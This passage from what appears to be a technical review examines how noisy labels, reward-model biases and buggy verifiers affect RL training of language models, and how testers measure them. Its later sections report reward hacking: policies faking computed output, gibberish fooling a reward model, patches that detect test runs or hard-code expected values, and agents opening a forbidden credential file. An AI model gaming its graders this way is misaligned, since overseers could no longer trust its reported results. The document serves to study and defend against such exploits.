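| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, short Python problems | Inverts all verdicts in a group together | Under 1 point lost at rates up to 20%, 2.0 points at 30% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Same | Inverts 10% of answers individually | Best score 3.6 points lower |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, grade-school maths | Flips 10% of verdicts | Two runs kept 91% and 106% of the clean gain |
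| *The Illusion of Diversity* | A 1.5B model, six benchmarks | 10% false negatives | 0.6 points lost |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Same | 10% false positives | 1.6 points lost |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Wrong keys taken from a model's own mistakes | Accuracy 1.5% lower with 10% wrong keys, 9.8% lower with all keys wrong |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models, database queries | Human errors in 62% of keys | Accuracy 5–12% lower |
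| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, decimal arithmetic | Random errors | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Egashira and colleagues | Same | Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier |

At low noise rates, the first two papers nearly agree. With 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points, and Zhu and Kang a loss of 1.5%. The "destructive" results come from datasets where most or all of the keys are wrong. Plesner and colleagues also found large losses at high rates, with the best score falling 8 points at 40% noise and 30 points at 50%. They don't claim a general threshold. Their validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

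The noise in that experiment was also unusually mild because it inverted every verdict in a group together, which exactly reverses the advantages. When 20% of groups are inverted, the policy gets the correct update four times out of five and the opposite update once, which leaves 60% of the signal on average. If every answer in a group is wrong, inverting the verdicts gives every answer a reward of one, and the policy still learns nothing from that question because the rewards are all equal.

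Flipping individual verdicts does more damage to such groups. In a group of eight wrong answers, a single false positive gets the largest possible advantage. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, the group has a 57% chance of containing at least one false positive, so questions that should provide no signal often mislead the model. This is consistent with the larger loss from individual flips in the table, though Plesner and colleagues ran that version only twice.

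They also redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so a question with an inverted verdict in one pass usually had a correct one in the next. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys stayed wrong throughout. A model had also produced those keys as answers, which made them easy for a similar policy to match. The policy's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong keys than on clean data. Training on wrong keys improved the policy no more than rewarding it for putting an answer in the required format.

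### Whether the noisy data were really noisy

Some of the apparent tolerance to label noise came from labels that were correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect maths answers came within 5% of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those "incorrect" answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

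They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the "incorrect" answers with these lists, and had a GPT-5 judge look for equivalent forms. This removed 16.4% of the dataset. The losses in the table come from training on the rest. If 16.4% were the true share of correct answers, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unlucky, or the cleaning may have missed some correct answers, in which case truly wrong keys do more harm than the experiment showed.

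Real false positives need checking too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on ordinary code tests with training on stricter ones. At first, 69% of the rewards given only by the ordinary tests seemed to go to incorrect programs. Further review lowered the figure to 48% because the stricter tests also had faults. The ordinary tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.2 points. These errors repeat, so a policy could in principle exploit them, but this policy received the extra reward without learning to trigger them more often.

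### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues isolated this difference by adding simple flaws to a perfect arithmetic checker. False negatives tied to a common way of formatting formulas only delayed training, because the policy learned to avoid the format. False positives were worse. One checker accepted answers close to the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, so the policy had little extra reward to gain from becoming more precise.

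When the trigger was the word "Certainly", the policy added it and mostly kept its correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the trigger was "python", the word itself did no harm, but the policy also wrote Python-like code and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

An overall error rate can't distinguish these cases. Egashira and colleagues found that a tolerance accepting near misses on both sides of the correct answer led to a plateau, while a one-sided tolerance led to collapse despite its lower error rate. The one-sided version probably did more harm because it rewards the policy for aiming away from the correct answer.

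According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage from a word trigger in these experiments tracked how often the initial policy used the word multiplied by how much advantage the policy gained from using it. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too little advantage for the policy to learn it. Testers can estimate both quantities from the initial policy's answers, but only for a trigger they already suspect.

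Tolerance for label noise also depends on the policy being trained. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions.

### Where reranking exaggerates the harm

Random verdict errors do more harm in reranking than in training, the reverse of the usual pattern. Hou used the same noisy verifier for both. With 10% of verdicts flipped, best-of-32 reranking kept 57% of the gain from a perfect verifier, while training kept nearly all of it. With 30% flipped, reranking kept 14%, while training kept 61% and 83% in two runs, though Hou measured those runs on a different set of questions.

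Random errors hurt reranking because each answer gets only one verdict. If only one of 32 answers is right and 10% of verdicts are flipped at random, the verifier accepts about three of the 31 wrong answers, and a random pick from the accepted answers is right only 27% of the time. Training combines thousands of verdicts, so the random errors largely cancel.

Random flips still have an average effect after the normalisation in group relative policy optimisation, because they increase the standard deviation by which the method divides. Hou argues that normalisation removes this effect exactly, which is too strong. On a question that the policy gets right 25% of the time, 10% flips cut the advantage gap between right and wrong answers from 2.31 to 1.75. The optimiser can offset a uniform reduction like this by rescaling its steps, which may be why the measured loss was so small.

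It is still unclear whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* found false positives more harmful, in averages over three runs. But false negatives can matter in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Xu and colleagues in which correcting them raised a policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates but concluded that their design couldn't separate their effects, because it applied each type of error to a whole group of answers at once. All the answers in a group get the same reward if every wrong answer is accepted or every right one is rejected, which leaves no training signal in either case.

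### Estimating error rates from a relabelled sample

The most direct way to measure noise is to have trusted graders check a random sample of verdicts. Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately is best, since one group is often much larger.

For example, suppose the initial policy writes 10,000 answers and the verifier accepts 3,000. Graders check 200 accepted answers and find 20 wrong, then check 200 rejected answers and find 10 right. Scaled up, this means 300 wrong answers among the accepted and 350 right ones among the rejected:

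| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,700 | 300 |
| Rejected | 350 | 6,650 |

The false-positive rate is 300/6,950, or 4.3% (95% interval roughly 3% to 6%), and the false-negative rate is 350/3,050, or 11.5% (roughly 7% to 19%). J is about 0.84 (roughly 0.77 to 0.89). The sample of 400 checked answers therefore rules out a J close to 0, but the upper end of the interval for the false-negative rate is still almost three times the lower end.

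A check that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in 100 examples when they last checked their GPT-5 judge, so they concluded with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 3%. For n examples with no errors, the limit at that confidence level is about 3/n. If 100 entries checked in a 10,000-entry answer key are all correct, the key could still contain up to about 300 errors.

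For some verifiers, graders need to check only the accepted answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a program that fails a valid public test must be wrong, while one that passes may still be wrong. This depends on the tests being valid, and Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 62% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

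Graders should also record what each misjudged answer looks like, because the error rate alone doesn't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Twenty false positives with nothing in common suggest noise that training may tolerate, but if 15 of them share a phrase or format, that feature may be triggering the errors.

### Agreement between annotators

Preference labels often have no trusted answer to check against, so testers measure how often annotators agree. If two annotators both prefer A but each mistakenly picks B 20% of the time, they agree on 68% of comparisons. Testers can work backwards from 68% agreement to the 20% error rate.

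That calculation fails when people have different tastes. Two annotators will agree 62% of the time if 90% of people prefer A and annotators slip 20% of the time, but also if 74% of people prefer A and nobody slips. Asking the same person to judge a pair again later can help tell slips from differences in taste, because a person whose taste is stable will change their answer only if they slipped one of the two times.

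Annotator agreement can also indicate how large the score gaps between responses should be, which helps because flipped labels shrink those gaps. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement, or the time an annotator took to answer, as a rough sign of how strong each preference was. It ranks comparisons by strength within similar groups, such as those from a single annotator, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. On synthetic data with simulated response times, this method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

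They also propose the Pearson distance correlation to test how well a reward model spaces its scores. Across random pairs of answers, it correlates the size of the true quality gap with the size of the predicted gap, ignoring which answer scored higher. A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still do poorly on this test. Calculating the correlation exactly requires true quality scores, which real preference datasets don't have.

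### Using a few clean labels

A single error rate can't correct noise that varies from one example to the next. Zhu and Kang tried methods that adjust rewards for an estimated error rate, along with other changes to the training algorithm. With half the answer keys wrong, none did clearly better than the basic method, and all scored more than 3% lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than training on clean data did.

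Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, instead estimate separate error rates for every example, using a small set of trusted labels. The method is for single answers marked good (1) or bad (0), such as likes, and not for pairs. A small network reads each answer x and predicts μ(x), the chance that a good answer was marked bad, and ν(x), the chance that a bad one was marked good. The method then converts each observed label r into an estimate of the true one:

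estimated label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.29 and a label of 0 becomes −0.14. These values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but their averages match the true labels. Good answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and bad answers average zero.

To train the network, Pan and colleagues match the noisy examples to the clean ones by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the lowest total cost. Matching two examples costs more if their texts differ in meaning or if the estimated label differs from the trusted one. The network adjusts its error rates to reduce this cost, so an answer's estimated label moves towards the trusted labels of similar answers. The reward model then trains with a corrected loss. For an example marked good, it is

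((1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad) / (1 − μ − ν)

Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if the estimated rates are correct and μ + ν is below one. They report that their method produces more accurate reward models than earlier noise-correction methods, and better policies after training.

The denominator, 1 − μ − ν, is Youden's J for that example. It is close to zero when the labels contain little information, which makes the correction unstable. At μ = ν = 0.4, the formula multiplies one loss by 3 and the other by −2, and a small error in the estimated rates has a large effect. Pan and colleagues note that the error rates generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so if the clean set is missing a kind of answer, the network can only extrapolate the rates from other kinds.

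## Can a reward's systematic preferences be measured on fixed answers?

A tester can measure many of a reward's systematic preferences without training a policy, if someone specifies which feature to test. But the size of a preference doesn't determine whether a policy will exploit it. In one experiment with eight equally large biases, six led to reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478.

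### Separating length from quality

The usual method is to score matched pairs, meaning two equally good versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as length, format or tone. Any difference in score is then due to that feature.

Suppose a reward model adds two points to an answer's score if it is right and half a point if it is long. A tester scores 1,000 answers, half of them long. Better answers are often longer, so 80% of the long answers are right, compared with 40% of the short ones.

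| | Right | Wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 long answers | 400, scoring 2.5 | 100, scoring 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 500 short answers | 200, scoring 2.0 | 300, scoring 0 | 0.8 |

Long answers score 1.3 points more than short ones on average, but only 0.5 of that is the length bonus. The other 0.8 arises because long answers are right more often, and a reward model with no length bonus would also produce that 0.8-point gap. If long answers were right 40% of the time and short ones 80%, the same biased model would score long answers 0.3 points lower on average and seem to penalize length.

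To measure the true effect of length, the tester pads a short correct answer with words that add nothing, and the score rises from 2.0 to 2.5. An accuracy benchmark would not detect this bonus, because every correct answer still outscores every wrong one.

Correlations can also mislead when they mix answers to different prompts, since a policy can only choose among answers to the prompt it gets. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of those correlations were further from zero than before.

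### Rewriting an answer twice

Testers usually have a language model write the matched versions, but the model tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

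For example, a short correct answer might contain typos that lower its score by 0.3 points, to 1.7. The rewriter lengthens the answer and also fixes the typos, which raises the score to 2.5, so length appears to add 0.8. When the rewriter shortens the answer again, the typos stay fixed and the score is 2.0. The difference between the two rewrites, 0.5, is the true effect of length.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. As they added more, both a raw comparison and a single rewrite showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the effect estimated from double rewriting stayed close to zero. On real reward models, raw comparisons gave much larger length effects than double rewriting did, so some reported length bias may come from the test data. Rewriting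 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature. The first assumption could easily fail for length, because a rewriter may add useful detail when it lengthens an answer and drop some when it shortens one. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the pairs to check that their quality matches.

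### Biases in current reward models

A strong preference isn't necessarily a bias, because people may share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made 100 matched pairs of answers for each of five features and had three people judge every pair. They tested four reward models and three language-model judges on the pairs. The models chose the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, since people liked structure too. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon.

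Testers need this pair-by-pair comparison as well as the overall rates. If people and a model each pick the flattering answer half the time, but independently of each other, their overall rates match even though they disagree on about half the pairs.

The preferences probably come partly from the training data. In a sample of the four reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers was structured, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices on the matched pairs, but at −0.12 with people's choices.

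Attempts to remove a bias can reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length and a padded version of the right answer that was almost three times as long. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent length bias, penalised it and more often scored the wrong answer above the padded right one.

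The same five models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model already ranked the correct answer first, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.

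Style can outweigh quality in a reward model's scores when the two conflict. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used human votes to build a test from pairs in which people preferred the less stylistically appealing answer. Five reward models chose the preferred answer 32.8% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and the worst scored 20.3%.

### Edits that should not change a ranking

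Perturbation tests make the same harmless edit to both answers, or to the prompt, and check whether the better answer still wins. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such edits to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and renamed variables in code. The reward model that was most accurate before the edits lost first place under 18 of them.

One of the tests exposed a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct maths answer in the benchmark ended in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one gave its result under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the reward models' original accuracy had come from the difference in formatting.

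Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model in the standard way. The edits lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on code and maths, although paraphrasing alone lowered it by only about 5 points. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the drop on chat from 15.3 points to 7.9, and also reduced the drop from edits not used in training.

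These drops show that a reward model is fragile, but most of them are little help in predicting what a policy would learn in training. Some edits encode the prompt in a simple cipher, but a policy doesn't write its own prompts. Others are adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program. The format swap is more informative because a policy could easily learn to put every answer in a box.

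### Accuracy that depends on who wrote the answers

To test whether a reward's accuracy depends on which generator wrote the answers, the tester has several generators answer the same questions, labels the answers, and calculates accuracy separately for each generator. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of right–wrong pairs correctly when generator A wrote both answers, but only 60% when generator B did. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair would give 75%, which is too high for a policy that writes like B. With 400 pairs per generator, the margin of error for each accuracy is about 5 points or less, so a 30-point gap would be clear.

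For a verifier, the tester should report the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, again separately for each generator, because overall accuracy can hide changes in these two shares.

Measuring accuracy separately for each source misses one kind of source bias. If the reward model adds half a point to every answer in source A's style, the ranking of A's answers among themselves doesn't change. The tester can detect this bonus by comparing the scores of equally good answers from A and B to the same question. In group relative policy optimisation, the bonus cancels out if every answer in the group receives it, but if only some answers resemble A's, training will favour those.

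Fein and colleagues looked for such style bonuses in 4,800 answers from 24 language models. They measured how likely each of ten open models was to write a given answer, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward model's score. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in size, but some models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. They interpret this as a preference for particular models' styles, which might also help explain why reward models work better on policies of their own lineage. But their test doesn't hold quality fixed, so answers typical of a strong model may score higher because they are better, as the long answers were in the first example.

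### Where reward models disagree

Matched pairs reveal only biases that someone thought to test, so some newer methods have a language model suggest features. *BiasScope* (2026), which studies language-model judges, has a second model read a judge's mistaken verdicts and the judge's explanations for them, then propose additions to the list of known biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences, adds the suspected features to rejected answers, and retrains the reward model with the altered answers.

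Several reward models can be compared without a list of features or any labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. They were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

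When reranking the same 16 samples, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, and they tended to give each other's choices scores that were too high. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on one of the reward models, disagreement among the reward models about its answers grew.

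When reward models disagree about an answer, the preference data didn't settle its reward, so a tester can use these disagreements to choose which answers people should check. Only score differences within a prompt are meaningful, so the tester should compare the models' rankings of answers to the same prompt, or subtract each model's average score for that prompt before comparing scores.

Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same bias from the same data. Using the mean or median score of five reward models reduced reward hacking in these experiments but didn't eliminate it. Policies trained for factual summaries still wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality still wrote ones that were too long. Matched pairs are a better test for these shared biases.

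### Whether a policy will exploit a measured bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how much more common a feature becomes at the RL optimum. For a single prompt, let p be the share of the initial policy's answers that have the feature. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, m₀ the average over the others and Z the average over all of them. Then

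change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

When the KL penalty is strong, this is close to p(1 − p)/β times the difference between the two groups' average scores. In the length example, that is the raw difference of 1.3 points, not the matched-pair effect of 0.5. The raw difference is a misleading measure of what the reward model responds to, but it is the right one to use for predicting how training will first change the policy, if it is calculated from the policy's own answers to a single prompt.

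The matched-pair effect matters more as the penalty weakens. Suppose the policy's answers to one question have the same mix as the 1,000 answers in the example. The table shows how common long answers are at the optimum, with and without the length bonus.

| KL penalty | With the length bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 50% | 50% |
| β = 10 | 53% | 52% |
| β = 0.5 | 84% | 66% |
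| β close to 0 | 100% | 67% |

Without the bonus, answers get longer only because right answers tend to be longer, and the share of long answers stops rising at 67%, which is the share of right answers that are long. Adding the bonus makes the share of long answers rise to 100%.

A reward can pass a matched-pair test for a feature and still make that feature more common. In an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four reward models gave a keyword no advantage in matched pairs, but they favoured answers containing it in best-of-N selection because those answers were better.

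Rare features grow slowly at first because the factor p(1 − p) is small for them. It is 0.25 for a feature found in half the answers and about 0.001 for one found in a thousandth of them. A rare feature can still become dominant if its score advantage is large enough, as the one-in-ten-thousand exploit did, but only if it appears in answers sampled during training.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding known biases to a reward. One judge model graded each answer against a rubric. In each run, a second judge model added 0.5 points for one feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and on medical questions from HealthBench. They counted hacking as having started at the step when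 the biased and clean rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Feature with a bonus | VerInstruct: start of hacking | VerInstruct: odds ratio | HealthBench: start of hacking | HealthBench: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Blessings | No hacking | – | Step 68 | 1.02 |
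| Particular format | Step 301 | 0.86 | No hacking | – |

The bonus was the same in all eight runs, so a matched-pair test would have found roughly the same bias each time. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that two of the runs showed no hacking because blessings are rare in answers to VerInstruct tasks and the format is rare in medical answers. They add that longer training might have led to hacking in those runs too.

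The odds ratio measures how the feature relates to quality early in training. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, over the first 60 steps. Features that were less common in successful answers, such as self-praise, took longer to spread. This fits the theory, since a feature gains less when the answers that contain it tend to lose points elsewhere. The rank correlation between the odds ratio and the starting step is −0.83, but it is based on six runs and excludes the two without hacking.

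A tester could estimate the odds ratio from the initial policy's answers, as long as the feature appears often enough to count. It is also useful to ask the policy to produce the feature. Qwen3-4B produced the particular words, blessings and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but the format in only 66%. The format also spread more slowly once hacking had begun. The share of answers using it took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

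Self-praise was the slowest to start but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean reward and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

Policies also exploit biases that nobody added on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with the reward model that had scored 20.3% on their style test. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331, but a separate model's ratings of their quality barely changed. Llama-3.2-3B's answers grew only from 301 words to 318, so the reward model's effect depended on the policy. Liu and colleagues then edited the reward model's final layer to weaken its response to features such as length and confidence. When trained with the edited version, Qwen3-4B wrote answers of 285 words that received higher quality ratings.

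### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting one measured bias can push a policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a leading reward model, with and without a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words and reward models already penalise it.

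A test on fixed answers can't reliably detect this kind of shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to a reward can have four different outcomes depending on the initial policy, even though every result on the fixed answers is the same. The correction can succeed cleanly, succeed but strengthen another bias, fail and strengthen another bias, or overcorrect and lower true quality. This holds even when the true reward of every test answer is known. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying the corrected reward on at least two initial policies, with best-of-N or a short training run, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

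### Rewards that follow the policy's own confidence

In self-rewarding training, the policy supplies its own reward, so there is no fixed scoring rule to test. One common version samples several answers to a question and gives a point to each one that matches the majority. If five of eight replies to 17 × 6 are 112 and three are 102, the five wrong replies get a point each and the three right ones get nothing. The update makes 112 more likely, which strengthens the majority next time. A policy that mostly answered 102 would get the opposite rewards for the same answers, so the reward's bias can't be defined without specifying the policy.

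*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures three aspects of the problem. Noise is the average gap between the reward and the correct verdict. Coupling is how closely the reward follows the policy's votes. Skew is whether the reward errs by being too high for wrong answers or too low for right ones, after allowing for how many answers are right. In the example, all eight rewards are wrong, so noise is at its maximum of 1. A softer rule that sets the reward for each answer to its share of the votes gives the wrong replies 0.625 and the right ones 0.375. This reduces the noise to 0.625 but still rewards the wrong replies more.

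In controlled arithmetic experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues separately varied the noise level, the type of error and the strength of the coupling. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Stronger coupling helped when the majority was right and did harm when it was wrong. In self-rewarding runs, noise built up during training and increasingly took the form of rewards for wrong answers. Having several policies vote together weakened this feedback loop, and performance came within 3.6% of that achieved by training with correct answers.

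Before training, a tester can give the initial policy a set of questions with known answers and measure how often its majority answer is wrong, and by what margin that answer wins the vote. But each update changes the votes and therefore the reward, so these measurements describe only the start of training.

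## Can exploits be found by attacking the reward directly?

Attacking a reward directly often finds exploits within a few attempts and for a few dollars, but finding none is only weak evidence that the reward is safe. An attacker uses the verifier's code, knowledge of common bugs or the scores of earlier attempts to search for bad answers that score highly, whereas sampling finds such answers only by chance.

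In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2. Random strings of tokens never outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The researchers then used group relative policy optimisation to train a language model, passing its output through a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary before the reward model scored it. Training raised the share of scrambled answers that outscored GPT-5's from 1.1% to 100%. All 800 answers after training were gibberish, but they scored 43.8 on average, against 17.5 for GPT-5's.

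This proves that very bad answers with very high scores exist, but not that ordinary training would reach them. The scrambling took the search into text that language models don't normally write, and the attack had no KL penalty. A slightly narrower search might also have missed them. In a second attack on the same reward model, answers of 2,048 tokens scored above 30 on average, but the same answers cut to their first 1,792 tokens scored only about 7.

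### Fuzzing a verifier's code

Fuzzing, a standard way to test software, generates many odd inputs and records the ones that the software mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for maths answers, tool calls and code. The fuzzer starts from tasks with known answers and generates replies with particular faults, such as two contradictory final answers, a tool call with a wrong argument, or a program that handles only the visible tests. It sends each reply to the verifier under test and to a stricter one. A wrong reply that only the verifier under test accepts is a candidate exploit.

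A fuzzer that tries each printable character on an English keyboard as a reply would expose the flaw in the arithmetic grader that accepts a lone opening brace within 95 attempts.

Ray planted bugs in verifiers and designed inputs to trigger them. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none. Because the bugs were planted, these rates show that the method works but don't measure how common such bugs are. An attacker that saw only the reward and chose from a pool of prepared replies found an exploit within four queries in all 100 maths trials and all 100 tool-call trials. All the experiments ran on an ordinary computer without a GPU.

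Fuzzing also shows which repairs matter. When Ray added checks to the maths verifier one at a time, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers it accepted from 100 out of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers caught nothing more, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest.

Ray then tried the inputs on existing open-source tools. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 replies that Ray's rules counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the correct value without stating it as the final answer, so whether they are false positives depends on what the task requires. The tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test did not show whether it would reject a bad call that it could read. A search that finds no exploits therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many inputs the verifier judged. A bug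 that both verifiers share also goes unnoticed.

### Scripted cheats as a release gate

Testers can turn known cheats into a permanent test. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a release gate for tasks in which a language model agent runs commands on a computer. Before anyone trains on a task, its grader must score honest solutions 1 and scripted cheats 0. One task is to write a small library and report the test results truthfully, even though every correct program fails one test. Another is to replace a leaked credential without opening other services' secrets.

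The two tasks have 40 scripted cheats of eight kinds, including false reports, faked test runs, tampering with files the grader reads, and disguised leaks of secrets. Most scripts do the whole job honestly and add one cheat, so a score of 0 can only be due to the cheat. Each task also has two honest solutions that use different methods, which helps catch a grader that accepts only one method. The gate runs without a language model.

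Later reviews still found exploits. One recognised the test data instead of solving the problem, and another hid a secret by rewriting it in a form the grader didn't check. Ghosh also found honest work that scored 0. After each discovery, Ghosh fixed the grader and added a script or software test so the same fault can't return unnoticed.

A grader can also catch a cheat only if the cheat leaves evidence that the grader reads. In the key-replacement task, Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 episodes, often during a final search for leftover copies of the old key. A grader that checked only the finished system would have missed all 11. Ghosh's grader caught them because a sensor outside the agent's control recorded each time the file was opened.

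Passing the gate proves that the grader rejects those 40 cheats. Ghosh also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took no rewarded shortcut in 127 episodes on eight tasks, only one of which is public. Even with no cases in 127 episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 2.4% per episode, and a training run may include hundreds of thousands of episodes. Ghosh warns that a policy trained against these graders may find exploits that ordinary episodes don't reveal.

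A model may also leave an existing exploit unused. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in text-based games and found that twelve models used them in only 17.2% of runs on average. GPT-5.4-mini never opened a planted solution file, but it exploited planted bugs in the game code in 40% of runs.

### Language models that attack a test suite

Fuzzers and scripts cover only the faults their writers thought of, whereas a language model can read a new task and invent cheats for it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each task has a bug report, a set of tests, and a gold patch, which is the project developers' own fix.

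The attacker saw the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and was told not to submit that fix. It proposed up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan ran the ones the attacker was confident about. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the gold patch.

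| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of these patches detected that a test was running, and others returned the value the test expected. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on other inputs may be a valid alternative fix. The attack by Sonnet 4 cost $1.43 in API fees. The attacks by Sonnet 5.5 cost $10.18, and checking how the passing patches behaved cost another $4.18.

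The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 of the 49 tasks over its three runs with the gold patch, so the stronger model must have hacked at least 24 of the 38 tasks that Sonnet 4 did not. Each run found only 28 or 29 of the 35.

A successful attack proves that a model, when asked to cheat, can write an incorrect patch that still earns the reward. A policy in training isn't asked to cheat and normally doesn't see the gold patch, but it gets many more attempts.

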